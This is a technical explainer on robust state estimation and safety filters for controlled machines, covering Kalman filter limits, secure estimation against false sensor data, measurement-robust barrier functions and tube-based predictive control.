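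Doyle's result means that a controller's optimality is no evidence that it is robust. A controller with a Kalman filter may still be robust, but engineers have to check the margins of each design. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), the counterexample led to considerable research in the 1980s on how to restore the margins.

Controllers learned from data can be fragile in the same way. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) study a version of Doyle's example in which time moves in steps and the strength of the actuator is unknown. They prove a lower limit on how much worse any learned controller must perform than the best controller for the true system. In this example, the limit is proportional to 1/(Nσ^(3/2)), where N is the number of recorded runs and σ, a small number, sets both the sensor noise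 and the penalty on control effort. If σ falls by a factor of 100, the learner needs about 1,000 times as many runs to keep the limit the same. A more accurate sensor makes the problem harder here because, combined with a small penalty on control effort, it makes the optimal controller very aggressive.

Lee and colleagues call this example contrived and say it has no immediate physical application, but they found similar sensitivity in a system that is stable without any control, so the problem is not limited to unstable systems. They also show that in discrete time, even the optimal controller with the true state has no guaranteed minimum margin, so a perfect state estimate does not by itself make a controller robust.

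### When control makes the estimate worse

Even with an exact model, the input can affect the estimation error if the sensors work better in some places than in others. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives a small example in which the variance of the sensor noise is 1 + x². The variance of the predicted state is 2 whatever the controller does. If the controller keeps the system at x = 0, the noise variance is 1, and the Kalman filter gives the new measurement a weight of 2/3. If the controller moves the system to x = 2, the noise variance is 5 and the weight falls to 2/7. After the measurement, the variance of the estimation error is 0.67 at x = 0 and more than twice that, 1.43, at x = 2.

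The basic safety filter doesn't account for this, because h measures how close the machine is to danger, not how well its sensors work there. If the proposed action leads into fog and satisfies the barrier condition at x̂, the filter passes it unchanged. In June 2026, the Zoox car drove into smoke, where visibility was worse.

An estimation error can reinforce itself by letting the vehicle move to where the estimate is worse. Suppose the sensor of the vehicle approaching the wall overstates the distance by half a metre at d_min, and by another half metre for every metre the vehicle moves closer. The vehicle then settles one metre too close, twice the original error. If the overstatement grows by a full metre for every metre travelled, the estimated distance stops falling as the vehicle approaches, and the filter lets it drive into the wall.

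In control theory, an input has a *dual effect* when it changes the quality of later estimates as well as the state. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, recount how Bar-Shalom and Tse proved, for a certain class of problems, that certainty equivalence is optimal when there is no dual effect. Bar-Shalom and Tse also argued the converse, but Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in that part of the proof and gave a counterexample, so certainty equivalence can be optimal even when there is a dual effect. Outside LQG problems, however, certainty equivalence is usually suboptimal because it ignores what the controller could learn by acting differently.

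Wang and colleagues study a system in which the measurement is y = θu + noise, where u is the input and θ is an unknown constant. For a car, θ could be how strongly the brakes slow it on the current road. If the noise has variance 1, one measurement reduces the variance of the estimate of θ from P to P/(1 + Pu²). Starting from P = 1, an input of 2 reduces the variance to 0.2, while an input of zero leaves it at 1, so a car that does not brake gets no information about its brakes. Since a safety filter changes the proposed action as little as possible, it may not brake until the estimated safety margin is almost gone. On an icy road, the car may then get its first evidence of ice when it no longer has room to stop.

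## Estimating the state when noise models and sensors cannot be trusted

The margin a safety filter needs depends on how large the estimation error can become. Engineers can bound this error if they know limits on the noise and all the sensors work. If they are unsure about the noise, they can choose an observer that relies less on a noise model. If some sensors give false readings, engineers need extra sensors, and a theorem gives the number required.

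### Predict, compare, correct

Suppose the car is driving towards the wall at 20 metres a second, and its radar measures the distance ten times a second. The wall is 38 metres away, but the observer's estimate is 40. The observer first predicts that the car will get two metres closer in the next tenth of a second, so its estimate drops to 38, while the true distance drops to 36. It then compares this prediction with the new radar reading, 36.2. The difference, 36.2 − 38 = −1.8 metres, is the *residual*. The observer multiplies the residual by a fraction K, called the *gain*, and adds the result to its prediction. If K is 0.5, the new estimate is 37.1 metres.

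The estimate was two metres too large and is now 1.1 metres too large. In general, this observer's error x − x̂ follows

new error = (1 − K)(old error + w) − Kn,

where w is the difference between the car's actual and predicted movement, and n is the radar's error. If the speed is right to within 1 metre a second, w is at most 0.1 metres. Suppose n never exceeds 0.3 metres. Each step then halves the old error and adds at most 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2 metres. Once the initial error has died away, the error cannot exceed 0.4 metres.

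Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, write the same calculation for any linear system. The state and the measurement follow

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu + N₁d
y = Cx + N₂d,

where d collects all the disturbances and sensor noise. The observer runs the same model with x̂ in place of x, without d, and adds K times the residual y − Cx̂. Subtracting the observer's equation from the system's gives the equation for the error e = x − x̂:

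rate of change of e = (A − KC)e + (N₁ − KN₂)d.

The designer chooses K so that the error would decay to zero if d were zero. If d never exceeds some limit, the error eventually stays within that limit times the *peak gain*, the largest possible ratio of peak error to peak disturbance. Engineers can calculate the peak gain from the matrices. A larger K usually makes old errors decay faster but lets more sensor noise into the estimate.

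For nonlinear systems, van Wijk and colleagues require a known, time-varying upper bound on the size of the estimation error, given a limit on the initial error. For some observers, the effect of the initial error provably shrinks exponentially at a known rate.

An observer can also estimate the disturbance. Chen, Gao and Lin (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control Under Uncertainty*, treat the disturbance as an extra part of the state. In their cruise-control example, a car measures its own speed and its distance to the car in front, but not the other car's speed. The observer estimates that speed from changes in the distance. This requires a limit on how fast the unknown quantity can change. If the car in front never accelerates or brakes at more than 4 metres per second squared, and the observer reacts within about a twentieth of a second, as in their simulation,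 the error in the estimated speed settles to at most 0.4 metres per second. That figure leaves out radar noise, which a faster observer would amplify.

### How a Kalman filter can be confident and wrong

A Kalman filter follows the same three steps but calculates K from the variances of the disturbances and the sensor noise. It has the smallest average squared error of any linear observer if the model is exact, the variances are correct, and the noise averages zero and is independent from one reading to the next. If the noise is also Gaussian, no nonlinear observer does better either.

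The filter also calculates the variance of its estimation error. In a linear system, this calculation uses the model, the assumed noise variances and the number of readings, but not the values of the readings. The calculated variance is therefore the same whether the readings fit the model well or badly.

Suppose the car is parked 38 metres from the wall, and every radar reading is two metres too high, on top of random noise with a standard deviation of one metre. The designer knows about the random noise but not the constant offset. With no other information about the distance, the Kalman filter averages the readings. After 100 of them, its calculated standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1 metres, but its estimate is near 40 metres, about 20 standard deviations from the true distance. After 10,000 readings, the calculated standard deviation is one centimetre and the error is still about two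 metres. The residuals average close to zero, so the designer can't detect the offset from them.

An error in the model can leave more evidence. If the filter's model assumes that the car cannot move, then after 100 readings the filter gives the next one a weight of only 1/101. If the car then rolls forward by a metre, the estimate changes by only about a centimetre at the next reading, but the residuals average about −1 metre, which a monitor could detect. Engineers often guard against this slow response by assuming larger disturbances than they expect, which keeps K from getting too small, but that would not correct the constant radar offset.

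The 0.4-metre bound for the moving car holds even if the radar has a constant offset, as long as the radar's total error stays within 0.3 metres, because the bound does not rely on errors cancelling out. The bound is therefore loose if the noise is independent, since averaging will keep the typical error well below it.

### Three ways to rely less on the noise model

Engineers who do not trust the Kalman filter's assumptions have several alternatives. Three common ones make different assumptions in their place:

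| Method | Input | Output | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-infinity filter | Readings, a model, and a target ratio γ of error to disturbance | One estimate, with a limit on total squared error | The model is right; the noise can have any pattern | Less accurate than a Kalman filter when the Kalman assumptions hold |
| Set-membership estimation | Readings, a model, and limits on the noise, disturbances and starting state | Every state consistent with these | The model and the limits are right | Heavy computation, or a set larger than necessary |
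| Robust statistics | More readings than necessary, and often a threshold for unusual ones | One estimate that a few bad readings cannot move far | Most readings are good | Some accuracy when all readings are good |

The H-infinity filter bounds the *energy* of the estimation error, meaning the sum of its squares over time. Whatever pattern the disturbances take, this energy is at most γ² times the combined energy of the disturbances, the sensor noise and the initial error. A smaller γ gives a tighter bound, but below some value of γ no filter can achieve it. As γ grows without limit, the filter approaches a Kalman filter.

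A limit on the error's energy can still allow a large error at a single step. Suppose γ is 2, the initial error is zero and the disturbance is 0.1 metres at each of 100 steps. The disturbance energy is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the error energy is at most 4. That allows an error of 0.2 metres at every step, or an error of 2 metres at one step and none at the others. A vehicle that must never get too close to a wall therefore needs a limit on the peak error. Stafström and colleagues cite a result that, in a linear system with one disturbance, one error signal and n state variables, the peak gain is at most 2n + 1 times the H-infinity gain. They use H-infinity methods to choose K because minimising the peak gain directly is usually complicated and can take a lot of computation.

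Set-membership estimation bounds the state at every step. Suppose the moving car is between 35 and 41 metres from the wall. In the next tenth of a second it moves 1.9 to 2.1 metres closer, so its distance must then be between 32.9 and 39.1 metres. The radar reads 36.2 with an error of at most 0.3, which narrows the range to between 35.9 and 36.5. A step later, the predicted range is 33.8 to 34.6. If the radar then reads 33.8, the distance must be between 33.8 and 34.1, a range half as wide as the radar alone would give. A safety filter can then require each action to be safe for every state within these bounds.

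If the radar had read 35 instead, its range of 34.7 to 35.3 would not have overlapped the prediction, and the set of possible states would have been empty. That happens only when the model or one of the limits is wrong. The set can also exclude the true state without being empty, if the designer chose limits that were too tight. With several state variables, the exact set can become more complicated at every step, so programs usually enclose it in a simpler shape such as a box or an ellipsoid, which includes states that the data rule out.

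Robust statistics deals with readings that no reasonable noise limit would cover. Suppose five thermometers in one room read 19.8, 20.0, 20.1, 20.3 and 80 degrees. The average is about 32, but the median, the middle reading, is 20.1. Statisticians compare such methods by their *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of bad readings that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. One bad reading is enough to do this to an average, while about half the readings must be bad to do it to a median. However, when there are many readings and all are good and Gaussian, the median needs about 57 per cent more of them than the average to be equally precise.

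The statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise between the average and the median. His method penalises small residuals by their square, as an average does, but large ones only in proportion to their size. With a threshold of half a degree, it gives 20.2 degrees for the five thermometers, because the reading of 80 shifts the estimate no more than a reading half a degree too high would. An observer can limit its corrections in the same way. But if its only sensor keeps giving false readings, the limited corrections add up, and the estimate can drift just as far, but more slowly.

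### False readings that pass a residual test

The usual way to look for a bad sensor is to raise an alarm when the residuals exceed a threshold. This often works for a broken meter, because its readings rarely fit those of the other meters. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed how it can fail against an attacker who knows the model.

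In a power grid, a control centre estimates n state variables from the readings of m meters. Liu and colleagues use a linear approximation in which the readings are y = Hx plus noise, where x is the state. The estimate x̂ is the weighted least-squares fit to the readings. The control centre raises an alarm if the size of the residual, ‖y − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold that engineers derive from the meter noise and the false-alarm rate they can accept.

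If an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, they change exactly as they would if the true state had changed by c. The least-squares estimate moves by c and the predicted readings move by Hc, so the residual stays the same. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

Suppose two quantities are 10 and 7, and three meters measure the first, the second and their difference, giving readings of 10, 7 and 3. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 12, the readings are inconsistent. If the attacker also changes the third to 5, the readings fit a state of 12 and 7 perfectly. Liu and colleagues prove that, with m meters and n state variables, an attacker with access to more than m − n meters can always make changes that keep the readings consistent. In this example, any two meters are enough. In their simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122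 meters, changing one chosen state variable by a chosen amount usually required access to only 10 meters.

A real attack would be harder because the attacker would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns. The attacker would also have to tamper with meters, many of which are inside protected substations, or intercept their data. Liu and colleagues also point out that the linear approximation is inaccurate for large grids and that experienced operators might notice something odd.

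This residual test checks one set of readings at a time, and a monitor that uses the whole record can detect more. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) defines an attack as undetectable if the readings match those that the system could have produced without an attack, from some other starting state. Suppose an attacker makes the car's radar reading jump by five metres. A monitor that checks single readings would accept the new distance as possible, but one that uses a model of the car's motion can detect that the jump is impossible. If the radar has instead always read two metres too high, its record is identical to that of a car that started two metres further back, and no analysis of the radar and speed readings can distinguish the two.

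Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a linear system has undetectable attacks exactly when an attack signal and a motion of the state can cancel each other's effects on the readings at every moment. For example, an attack that adds two metres to every radar reading cancels the effect of a constant shift of minus two metres in the car's position.

A test signal, such as a brief tap on the brakes at a random time, can expose an attacker who replays old recordings, because the recordings do not show the tap. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that test signals do not help against undetectable attacks. In a linear system, the response to the tap adds to the other readings, so an attack that cancels out without the tap still cancels out with it. Their theorems are about the worst case, in which the attacker knows the model and the full state.

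With noise, an attacker can also exploit the tolerance that the alarm needs. Stafström and colleagues consider an attacker who replaces every measurement with the observer's own prediction plus a false residual a, kept just small enough to avoid an alarm. The error then follows

rate of change of e = Ae + N₁d − Ka.

The normal equation's −KCe term, which corrects the error, is missing. For the moving car, the residual can reach 0.8 metres without any attack: 0.4 from the old error, 0.1 from the car's movement and 0.3 from the radar. An alarm that must never go off falsely has to tolerate a residual of this size. The attacker can therefore add 0.8 metres to every prediction, which raises the estimate by an extra 0.4 metres each time. If the car moves as predicted, the estimate shifts by two metres in half a second without an alarm, and the shift can keep growing without limit.

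Stafström and colleagues prove that the error under such an attack can stay bounded only if the system is stable without the observer's corrections. The car's distance is not stable in this way, because nothing brings it back to a fixed value. Even in a stable system, if the threshold is high enough to rule out false alarms, their calculated error bound under attack is at least as large as the normal one, and usually larger. A lower threshold limits what the attacker can do but causes false alarms. A smaller K also helps, but with K = 0 the observer ignores its sensors.

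### How many false sensors an estimate can survive

When an attacker controls only some of the sensors, the others can limit how much the attacker distorts the estimate. Suppose five thermometers measure a room's temperature, and two of them are false. The three correct ones read 19.8, 20.0 and 20.3 degrees. The median of all five lies between 19.8 and 20.3, whatever the false readings are. A median above 20.3 would require at least three readings above 20.3, but only the two false ones can be that high. The same reasoning rules out a median below 19.8.

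If two of a room's four thermometers give false readings, the four readings might be 20, 20, 25 and 25 degrees. These readings fit a room at 20 degrees, with the second pair false, just as well as a room at 25 degrees, with the first pair false. The disagreement shows that some of the readings are wrong, but no calculation can recover the temperature from them.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove the general version for linear systems without noise. The attacker chooses up to s sensors, keeps the same ones throughout and can give them any readings. The state can always be recovered if and only if the system remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed, meaning that the uncorrupted readings of the remaining sensors over the record would still determine the state. *Secure State Estimation against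 Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls this condition 2s-sparse observability.

The number 2s comes from the same ambiguity as with the four thermometers. Suppose two states differ only in the readings of 2s sensors, and half of those sensors give the readings for the first state while the other half give those for the second. The remaining sensors fit both states, so no algorithm can tell which half is false. Conversely, if two different states could each explain the same record with at most s false sensors, they would differ on at most 2s sensors, which the condition rules out.

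The number of false sensors must therefore be less than half of the total. Five sensors can tolerate at most two false ones, and four can tolerate one. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear systems reach this maximum, but their result does not cover systems whose matrices have special structure, as those of real machines often do. Suppose a car has two radars that measure distance and three wheel sensors that measure speed. Although the car has five sensors, its distance affects only the two radar readings, so a single false radar is enough to make the distance unrecoverable.

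The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but by the same rule it would have needed three to identify a faulty one, so that two correct vanes could outvote it. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove a corresponding rule for attacks in general: some attack on s components escapes identification exactly when some attack on at most 2s components escapes detection.

A better controller would not remove the need for these sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that, broadly, if any output-feedback controller can stabilise a system despite false sensor readings, the state can also be estimated despite them.

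The theorem assumes a limit s on the number of false sensors, and the readings cannot confirm that limit. If three of the five thermometers are false and agree on 25 degrees, the median is 25 and the two correct ones look faulty. This could easily happen without an attacker, such as when three thermometers of the same model hang in the same patch of sunlight. Engineers therefore have to justify the limit by examining how the sensors can fail. Extra copies of one sensor add little protection against a fault that affects all of them.

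### The cost of finding the false sensors

Even when the state is recoverable, finding it can take a lot of computation. The best possible method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. Fawzi and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. They propose minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead, which computers can do efficiently. For the thermometers, the result is the median.

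The faster method can fail where the exact one succeeds. Suppose three sensors should read 3x, x and x, the true x is 0, and the first sensor falsely reads 3. The exact method returns x = 0 because that requires one false sensor, while x = 1 would require two. But the total discrepancy is 3 for x = 0 and 2 for x = 1, so the faster method returns x = 1. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the faster method always works if, for any difference between two states, every group of s sensors responds less in total than all the other sensors together. This example violates that condition because the first sensor responds more than the other two combined.

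Checking in advance whether a system satisfies the 2s condition is also hard, because the obvious method is to remove each combination of 2s sensors in turn and test whether the system is still observable. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) proves that this kind of check is coNP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast for every system. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) uses a solver for logical constraints to search for the false sensors.

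Gootzen and Chong (2026), in *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements*, extend the guarantee to linear systems with an added nonlinear part whose slope stays within known limits. Assuming at most s of the p sensors are false, they run one observer for every group of p − s sensors and one for every group of p − 2s. They then choose the larger group whose estimate agrees best with those of the smaller groups inside it.

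At least one of the larger groups contains only correct sensors, so its estimate is close to those of all its smaller groups. Any other larger group contains at most s false sensors, which leaves at least p − 2s correct ones, so at least one of its smaller groups contains only correct sensors. If the larger group's estimate were badly wrong, it would differ from that smaller group's estimate. The resulting error bound depends on the noise, the disturbances and the gaps between readings, but not on how large the false readings are.

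Gootzen and Chong simulated a local electricity grid with five customers, whose voltage readings arrived at irregular intervals of up to a second. Two of the five meters gave false readings, off by up to about 11 and 16 volts on a 230-volt supply. The estimated voltages had a typical error of 0.02 volts. The design assumes that the same meters give false readings throughout and that all customers send their readings at the same moment, which Gootzen and Chong acknowledge may not be realistic.

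This simulation needed 15 observers, ten for the groups of three sensors and five for the single sensors. With 21 sensors, ten of them false, the same design would need more than 350,000.

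## Safety filters that work from an estimate

In the braking example, the car was travelling at 20 metres a second but its speedometer read 18, so the filter braked 32.4 metres from the wall instead of the necessary 40. If the engineers can show that the speedometer is never wrong by more than 2 metres a second, the filter can add 2 to every reading before it calculates the stopping distance. At a reading of 18, the result is 20²/10 = 40 metres, and the car stops in time.

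The filter cannot detect when the speedometer is right, so it adds 2 metres a second to every reading. At a reading of 20, it allows for a speed of 22 and starts braking 48.4 metres from the wall. If the car is really doing 20 and brakes fully, it stops 8.4 metres short of the wall. Adding the error bound restores the guarantee, but the car brakes earlier than it needs to on almost every approach.

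### A stricter barrier condition

Besides keeping a margin, a filter has to choose an input that satisfies the barrier condition at the true state. Ideally, it would look for an input that satisfies the condition at every state the measurement allows. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that this can be hard to verify and to compute. They replace it with one stricter condition at the estimate:

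∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + δ(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖).

Here δ is the error bound and ‖u‖ is the size of the input. If there is always an input that satisfies this condition, h is a *measurement-robust control barrier function*.

Each of the three constants is the most that one part of the safety condition can change per unit of change in the state. L₁ applies to ∇h·f, the drift of the safety margin without any input; L₂ to α(h), the rate at which the margin may shrink; and L₃ to ∇h·g, the effect of the input on the margin. L₃ multiplies ‖u‖ because a larger input magnifies any error in ∇h·g. Since the true state x is at most δ from the estimate x̂, the added terms are at least as large as the combined change in these parts between the two states. Any input that satisfies the stricter condition at x̂ therefore satisfies the ordinary one at x.

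For the vehicle that approaches a wall and can change speed instantly, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ equals α, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d̂ − d_min − δ).

With a minimum distance of three metres and an error bound of two metres, the vehicle settles at an estimated distance of five metres. The true distance is then three metres (the minimum) if the estimate is two metres too large, five metres if it is correct, and seven metres if it is two metres too small.

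When the error bound is too large, no input may satisfy the stricter condition. Dean and colleagues show that, without limits on the input, one exists at a given estimate if

δ < ‖∇h·g‖/L₃ or δ < (∇h·f + α(h))/(L₁ + L₂).

The filter can find an input that satisfies its constraint only if the input's effect on the margin is large compared with the uncertainty about it, or if the system is safe enough without any input. Engineers often add a *slack variable*, which lets the filter break the constraint at a high penalty. The filter then always returns an input, but that input may not be safe.

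Cosner and colleagues tested the method on a real Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera. They compared its estimates with more accurate measurements and chose an error bound of 0.4 metres. The Segway had to stay behind a line at two metres while its operator drove it forward at its top speed of 1 metre a second, and the filter recalculated the input 250 times a second. With a filter that ignored the estimation error, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed behind it. With the measurement-robust filter, both the true and estimated positions stayed behind the line.

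This was a single driving scenario, and the guarantee depended on estimated numbers. The researchers found some of the Lipschitz constants by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest slope they saw. A steeper slope between the samples would have made the margin too small.

### Errors larger than expected

If the vehicle's filter allows for two metres of error and the estimate is three metres too large, the vehicle settles one metre too close. In this simple case, the violation equals the error beyond the margin. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that measurement-robust filters have no general guarantee of this kind. In one of their simulations, an unstable system started slightly outside the safe set, and its state grew without limit when the estimation error was large enough.

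Their own filter does not need an error bound to choose its inputs. It requires

∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h) + γ₁s + γ₂s²,

where s is the size of ∇h·g and the designer chooses the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. The proof uses the conversion of an estimation error into an input error, k(x̂) − k(x). If the input error is at most D, it can reduce the rate of change of h by at most sD.

When D is no larger than γ₁, the term γ₁s covers the whole reduction, and the system stays in the original safe set. When D is larger, the uncovered part is (D − γ₁)s − γ₂s², which can never exceed (D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), whatever s is. The system may then leave the original set, but it stays in an enlarged set where

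h(x) ≥ −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α).

When γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 and α = 0.5, the original guarantee still holds with an input error of 1. With an error of 1.5, h can fall to −0.125, and with an error of 3, it can fall to −2.

Nanayakkara and colleagues prove this two-part result for estimation errors up to a limit that depends on the controller and on how far the designer will enlarge the set. The enlarged set is useful if the formal safety boundary lies some distance before real damage, as when the boundary is a line painted a metre before a wall. Engineers still need an error bound to know whether the system will stay in the original set and, if not, how much larger the set becomes.

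Raising γ₁ and γ₂ adds slack, but it also makes the controller react more sharply to small changes in the estimate, so the same estimation error causes a larger input error. Beyond some point, raising them makes the filter less tolerant of estimation error.

### Using the observer's error bound

Dean and colleagues assume that a single measurement determines the state to within the error bound. This is often unrealistic, since one camera image may show where a vehicle is but not how fast it is moving. An observer can estimate the speed from a series of readings, and the estimate can have an error bound that shrinks as readings accumulate. *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2022) gives two ways to build a filter around such an observer.

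One way is to let the margin shrink along with the error bound. Write δ(t) for the bound at time t and L for the Lipschitz constant of h. The true state is safe as long as h(x̂) is at least Lδ(t), so the filter treats h(x̂) − Lδ(t) as a barrier function and requires

rate of change of h(x̂) ≥ −α(h(x̂) − Lδ(t)) + L × (rate of change of δ(t)).

The filter can calculate the left side because it has the observer's equations, including the corrections from new measurements. The last term is negative while the error bound is shrinking, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. Suppose the error bound for the vehicle approaching the wall starts at 2 metres and settles at 0.4 metres. The vehicle must at first keep an estimated distance of at least 5 metres from the wall, but later the estimate can fall to 3.4 metres.

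Without noise or disturbance, the error bound δ(t) can shrink to zero. Agrawal and Panagou show that if it shrinks at a proportional rate of at least α, the filter can leave out the terms containing δ(t). It can then treat the estimate as the true state, provided the estimate starts far enough inside the safe set. With persistent noise, the error bound settles above zero and the filter has to keep some margin.

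The other way is to find one input that is safe for every state that is possible given the observer's estimate. To compute this input quickly, Agrawal and Panagou assume that each part of the input acts on the safety margin in the same direction in all of these states. A drone that may be on either side of a pole can violate this assumption, because steering left increases its clearance in one case and reduces it in the other. They also assume that the actuators have no limits.

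In a test of this design, the controller commanded a small quadrotor drone to fly a figure of eight, part of which lay beyond a physical barrier. With a standard filter that treated the estimate as the true state, the drone slowed down as it approached the barrier but still crashed into it. With the new filter, the drone stayed clear of the barrier.

The drone's observer was a type of Kalman filter, and the researchers treated its 99.8 per cent confidence region as though it were certain to contain the true state. The theorem requires that certainty, so the flight did not strictly satisfy its assumptions.

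### Two tubes around a planned path

*Model predictive control* builds safety into planning instead of correcting each proposed action. At every step, the controller plans a series of inputs whose predicted path satisfies the constraints, applies only the first input, and plans again. If the controller has only a state estimate, the true state will differ from that estimate, and later measurements will move the estimate away from the planned path.

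*Adaptive Output Feedback Model Predictive Control* (Dey, Dhar and Bhasin, 2022) uses two tubes to account for how far the estimate can stray from the plan and how far the true state can be from the estimate. The inner tube contains every path the estimate might take. Adding all the possible estimation errors to it gives a wider outer tube, which contains the true state. For example, if the estimate can stray up to 0.3 metres from the plan and the estimation error is at most 0.4 metres, a vehicle that must stay 3 metres from a wall has to plan to stay at least 3.7 metres away.

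The controller must also avoid following a safe plan into a position from which no safe plan exists. Dey and colleagues prove *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the controller can find a plan now, it can find one at every later step. Their proof covers linear systems with one input and one output. *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (Dey and Bhasin, 2025) uses the same two-tube structure for systems with external disturbances.

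Tubes can take a lot of computation. *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (Lorenzetti and Pavone, 2019) uses a single tube of constant width for linear systems. This makes the online optimisation no more complex than if the controller had the true state, but the tube has to be wide enough for the worst error at any time. *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (2021) uses current bounds on the error instead, and simplifies the tube calculation to a tightening of the constraints.

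### Making sure that a safe action exists

A filter may demand more braking than the brakes can deliver. van Wijk and colleagues address this by requiring the system always to have a safe way out that respects its input limits. Their method, *output feedback backup control barrier functions*, has five steps:

1. Engineers choose a *backup controller*, such as one that brings a car to a halt, and a small *backup set* of states in which it can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, this could be the set of states in which it is almost stationary and well clear of the wall. The backup controller has to work from the estimate too.
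2. While the system runs, the filter repeatedly predicts the path that the backup controller would produce over the next few seconds, starting from x̂. This prediction leaves out future corrections to the estimate, because they depend on measurements that do not exist yet.
3. The filter puts a tube around the predicted path, wide enough to contain the true path.
4. It requires the whole tube to lie in the safe set and the end of the tube to lie in the backup set. A simple way to ensure this is to require h along the predicted path to be at least its Lipschitz constant times the tube's radius, with a similar condition for the backup set at the end.
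5. It changes the proposed input as little as possible while keeping these conditions true as the estimate moves.

Cosner and colleagues also used a backup controller on their Segway, but van Wijk and colleagues point out that their method did not account for how an error in the current state grows along the predicted path. The new method bounds this growth. After τ seconds, the radius of the tube is

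δ·exp((L_f + L_g·ū)τ),

where δ is the current error bound, L_f and L_g are the Lipschitz constants of f and g, and ū is the largest input the backup controller can use. If δ is 0.1 and L_f + L_g·ū is 1 per second, the radius is 0.74 after two seconds and 14.8 after five. A backup controller that needs five seconds to reach the backup set may therefore require an impossibly wide margin.

This formula holds for a broad class of systems, so it is often far too cautious for a particular one. For an object moving along a line with acceleration as its input, L_f + L_g·ū is 1, but an error of 0.1 metres a second in its speed adds only 0.1 metres to the position error each second. Van Wijk and colleagues give a tighter formula for linear systems that accounts for this, and it gives a radius of 0.24 after two seconds and 0.52 after five. They also derive a bound for systems in which the backup controller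 pulls neighbouring paths together, which can keep the tube narrow.

Even with the tube, the optimisation in step 5 may have no solution, in which case the backup controller takes over. This controller never exceeds the input limits, and the filter has already checked that it can bring every state in the tube safely to the backup set. A safe action within the input limits therefore always exists as long as the assumptions hold. In the simulations, the optimisation never failed, so the backup controller never took over.

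In one simulation, an object moving on a line had to stay within two units of the origin. Only its position was measured, with some noise, and the initial estimation error could be up to 0.2. The object stayed within its limits. In the other simulation, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation below 0.1 radians a second, with an initial error of up to a fifth of that limit. The spacecraft exceeded the limit with an ordinary backup filter that treated the estimate as the true state, but not with the new filter.

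Neither simulation tested the complete proof. In the example with the object on a line, the researchers left out some terms that account for changes in the tightened constraints. For the spacecraft, they assumed an error bound that shrank over time instead of deriving one.

Besides observability and limited noise, the theorem assumes that no disturbance acts on the motion. A gust of wind, a slope or worn brakes would break this assumption. Van Wijk and colleagues have handled disturbances in related work, but only by assuming that the true state was known.

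### The cost of margins

Safety margins can keep a machine safe but stop it from doing its task. In one of the corridor simulations by Nanayakkara and colleagues, γ₁ and γ₂ were both 2 and the errors were at most 0.1 in each part of the state. The robot stayed near the centre line and did not follow its target path.

Margins also add up when several quantities are uncertain. Suppose the car's speed may be 2 metres a second higher than its reading of 20, the wall may be 2 metres closer than estimated and the brakes may be 10 per cent weaker than specified. To be certain of stopping in time, the car must start braking when its estimated distance from the wall is 22²/9 + 2 = 55.8 metres, compared with 40 if all the numbers were exact. The three errors may almost never reach their limits together, but a worst-case guarantee must hold even when they do.

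Part of the safety margin comes from rough calculations, and engineers can reduce it without changing the sensors. In the braking example, a single Lipschitz constant for all speeds up to 40 metres a second gives a margin of 16 metres for a 2-metre-a-second error. For a reading of 20 metres a second, the exact calculation gives 8.4 metres. In *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes*, Dey and Bhasin (2026) update the shape of the tube as the estimates of the state and the model improve, so the controller does not have to keep its initial margin throughout.

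Another way to reduce the margin is to estimate the disturbance instead of assuming the worst one, as Chen and colleagues do in their cruise-control example. They also suggest dropping part of the margin once the observer that produces the estimate has settled. That makes the filter less cautious, but the proof no longer covers the period after a sudden change in the disturbance, while the observer is settling again.

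Engineers can also limit how often the safety controller acts. *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems* (He and Tanaka, 2022) gives the example of a robot that assists a person's movements. If a safety controller ran the robot all the time, the robot would be safe but would not assist anyone. The paper's method uses only the measured output and the input to calculate an upper bound on how close the true state could be to the edge of the safe set. The safety controller takes over when this bound gets too high and hands control back when the risk has passed. If the bound is loose, the safety controller will take over more often than necessary.

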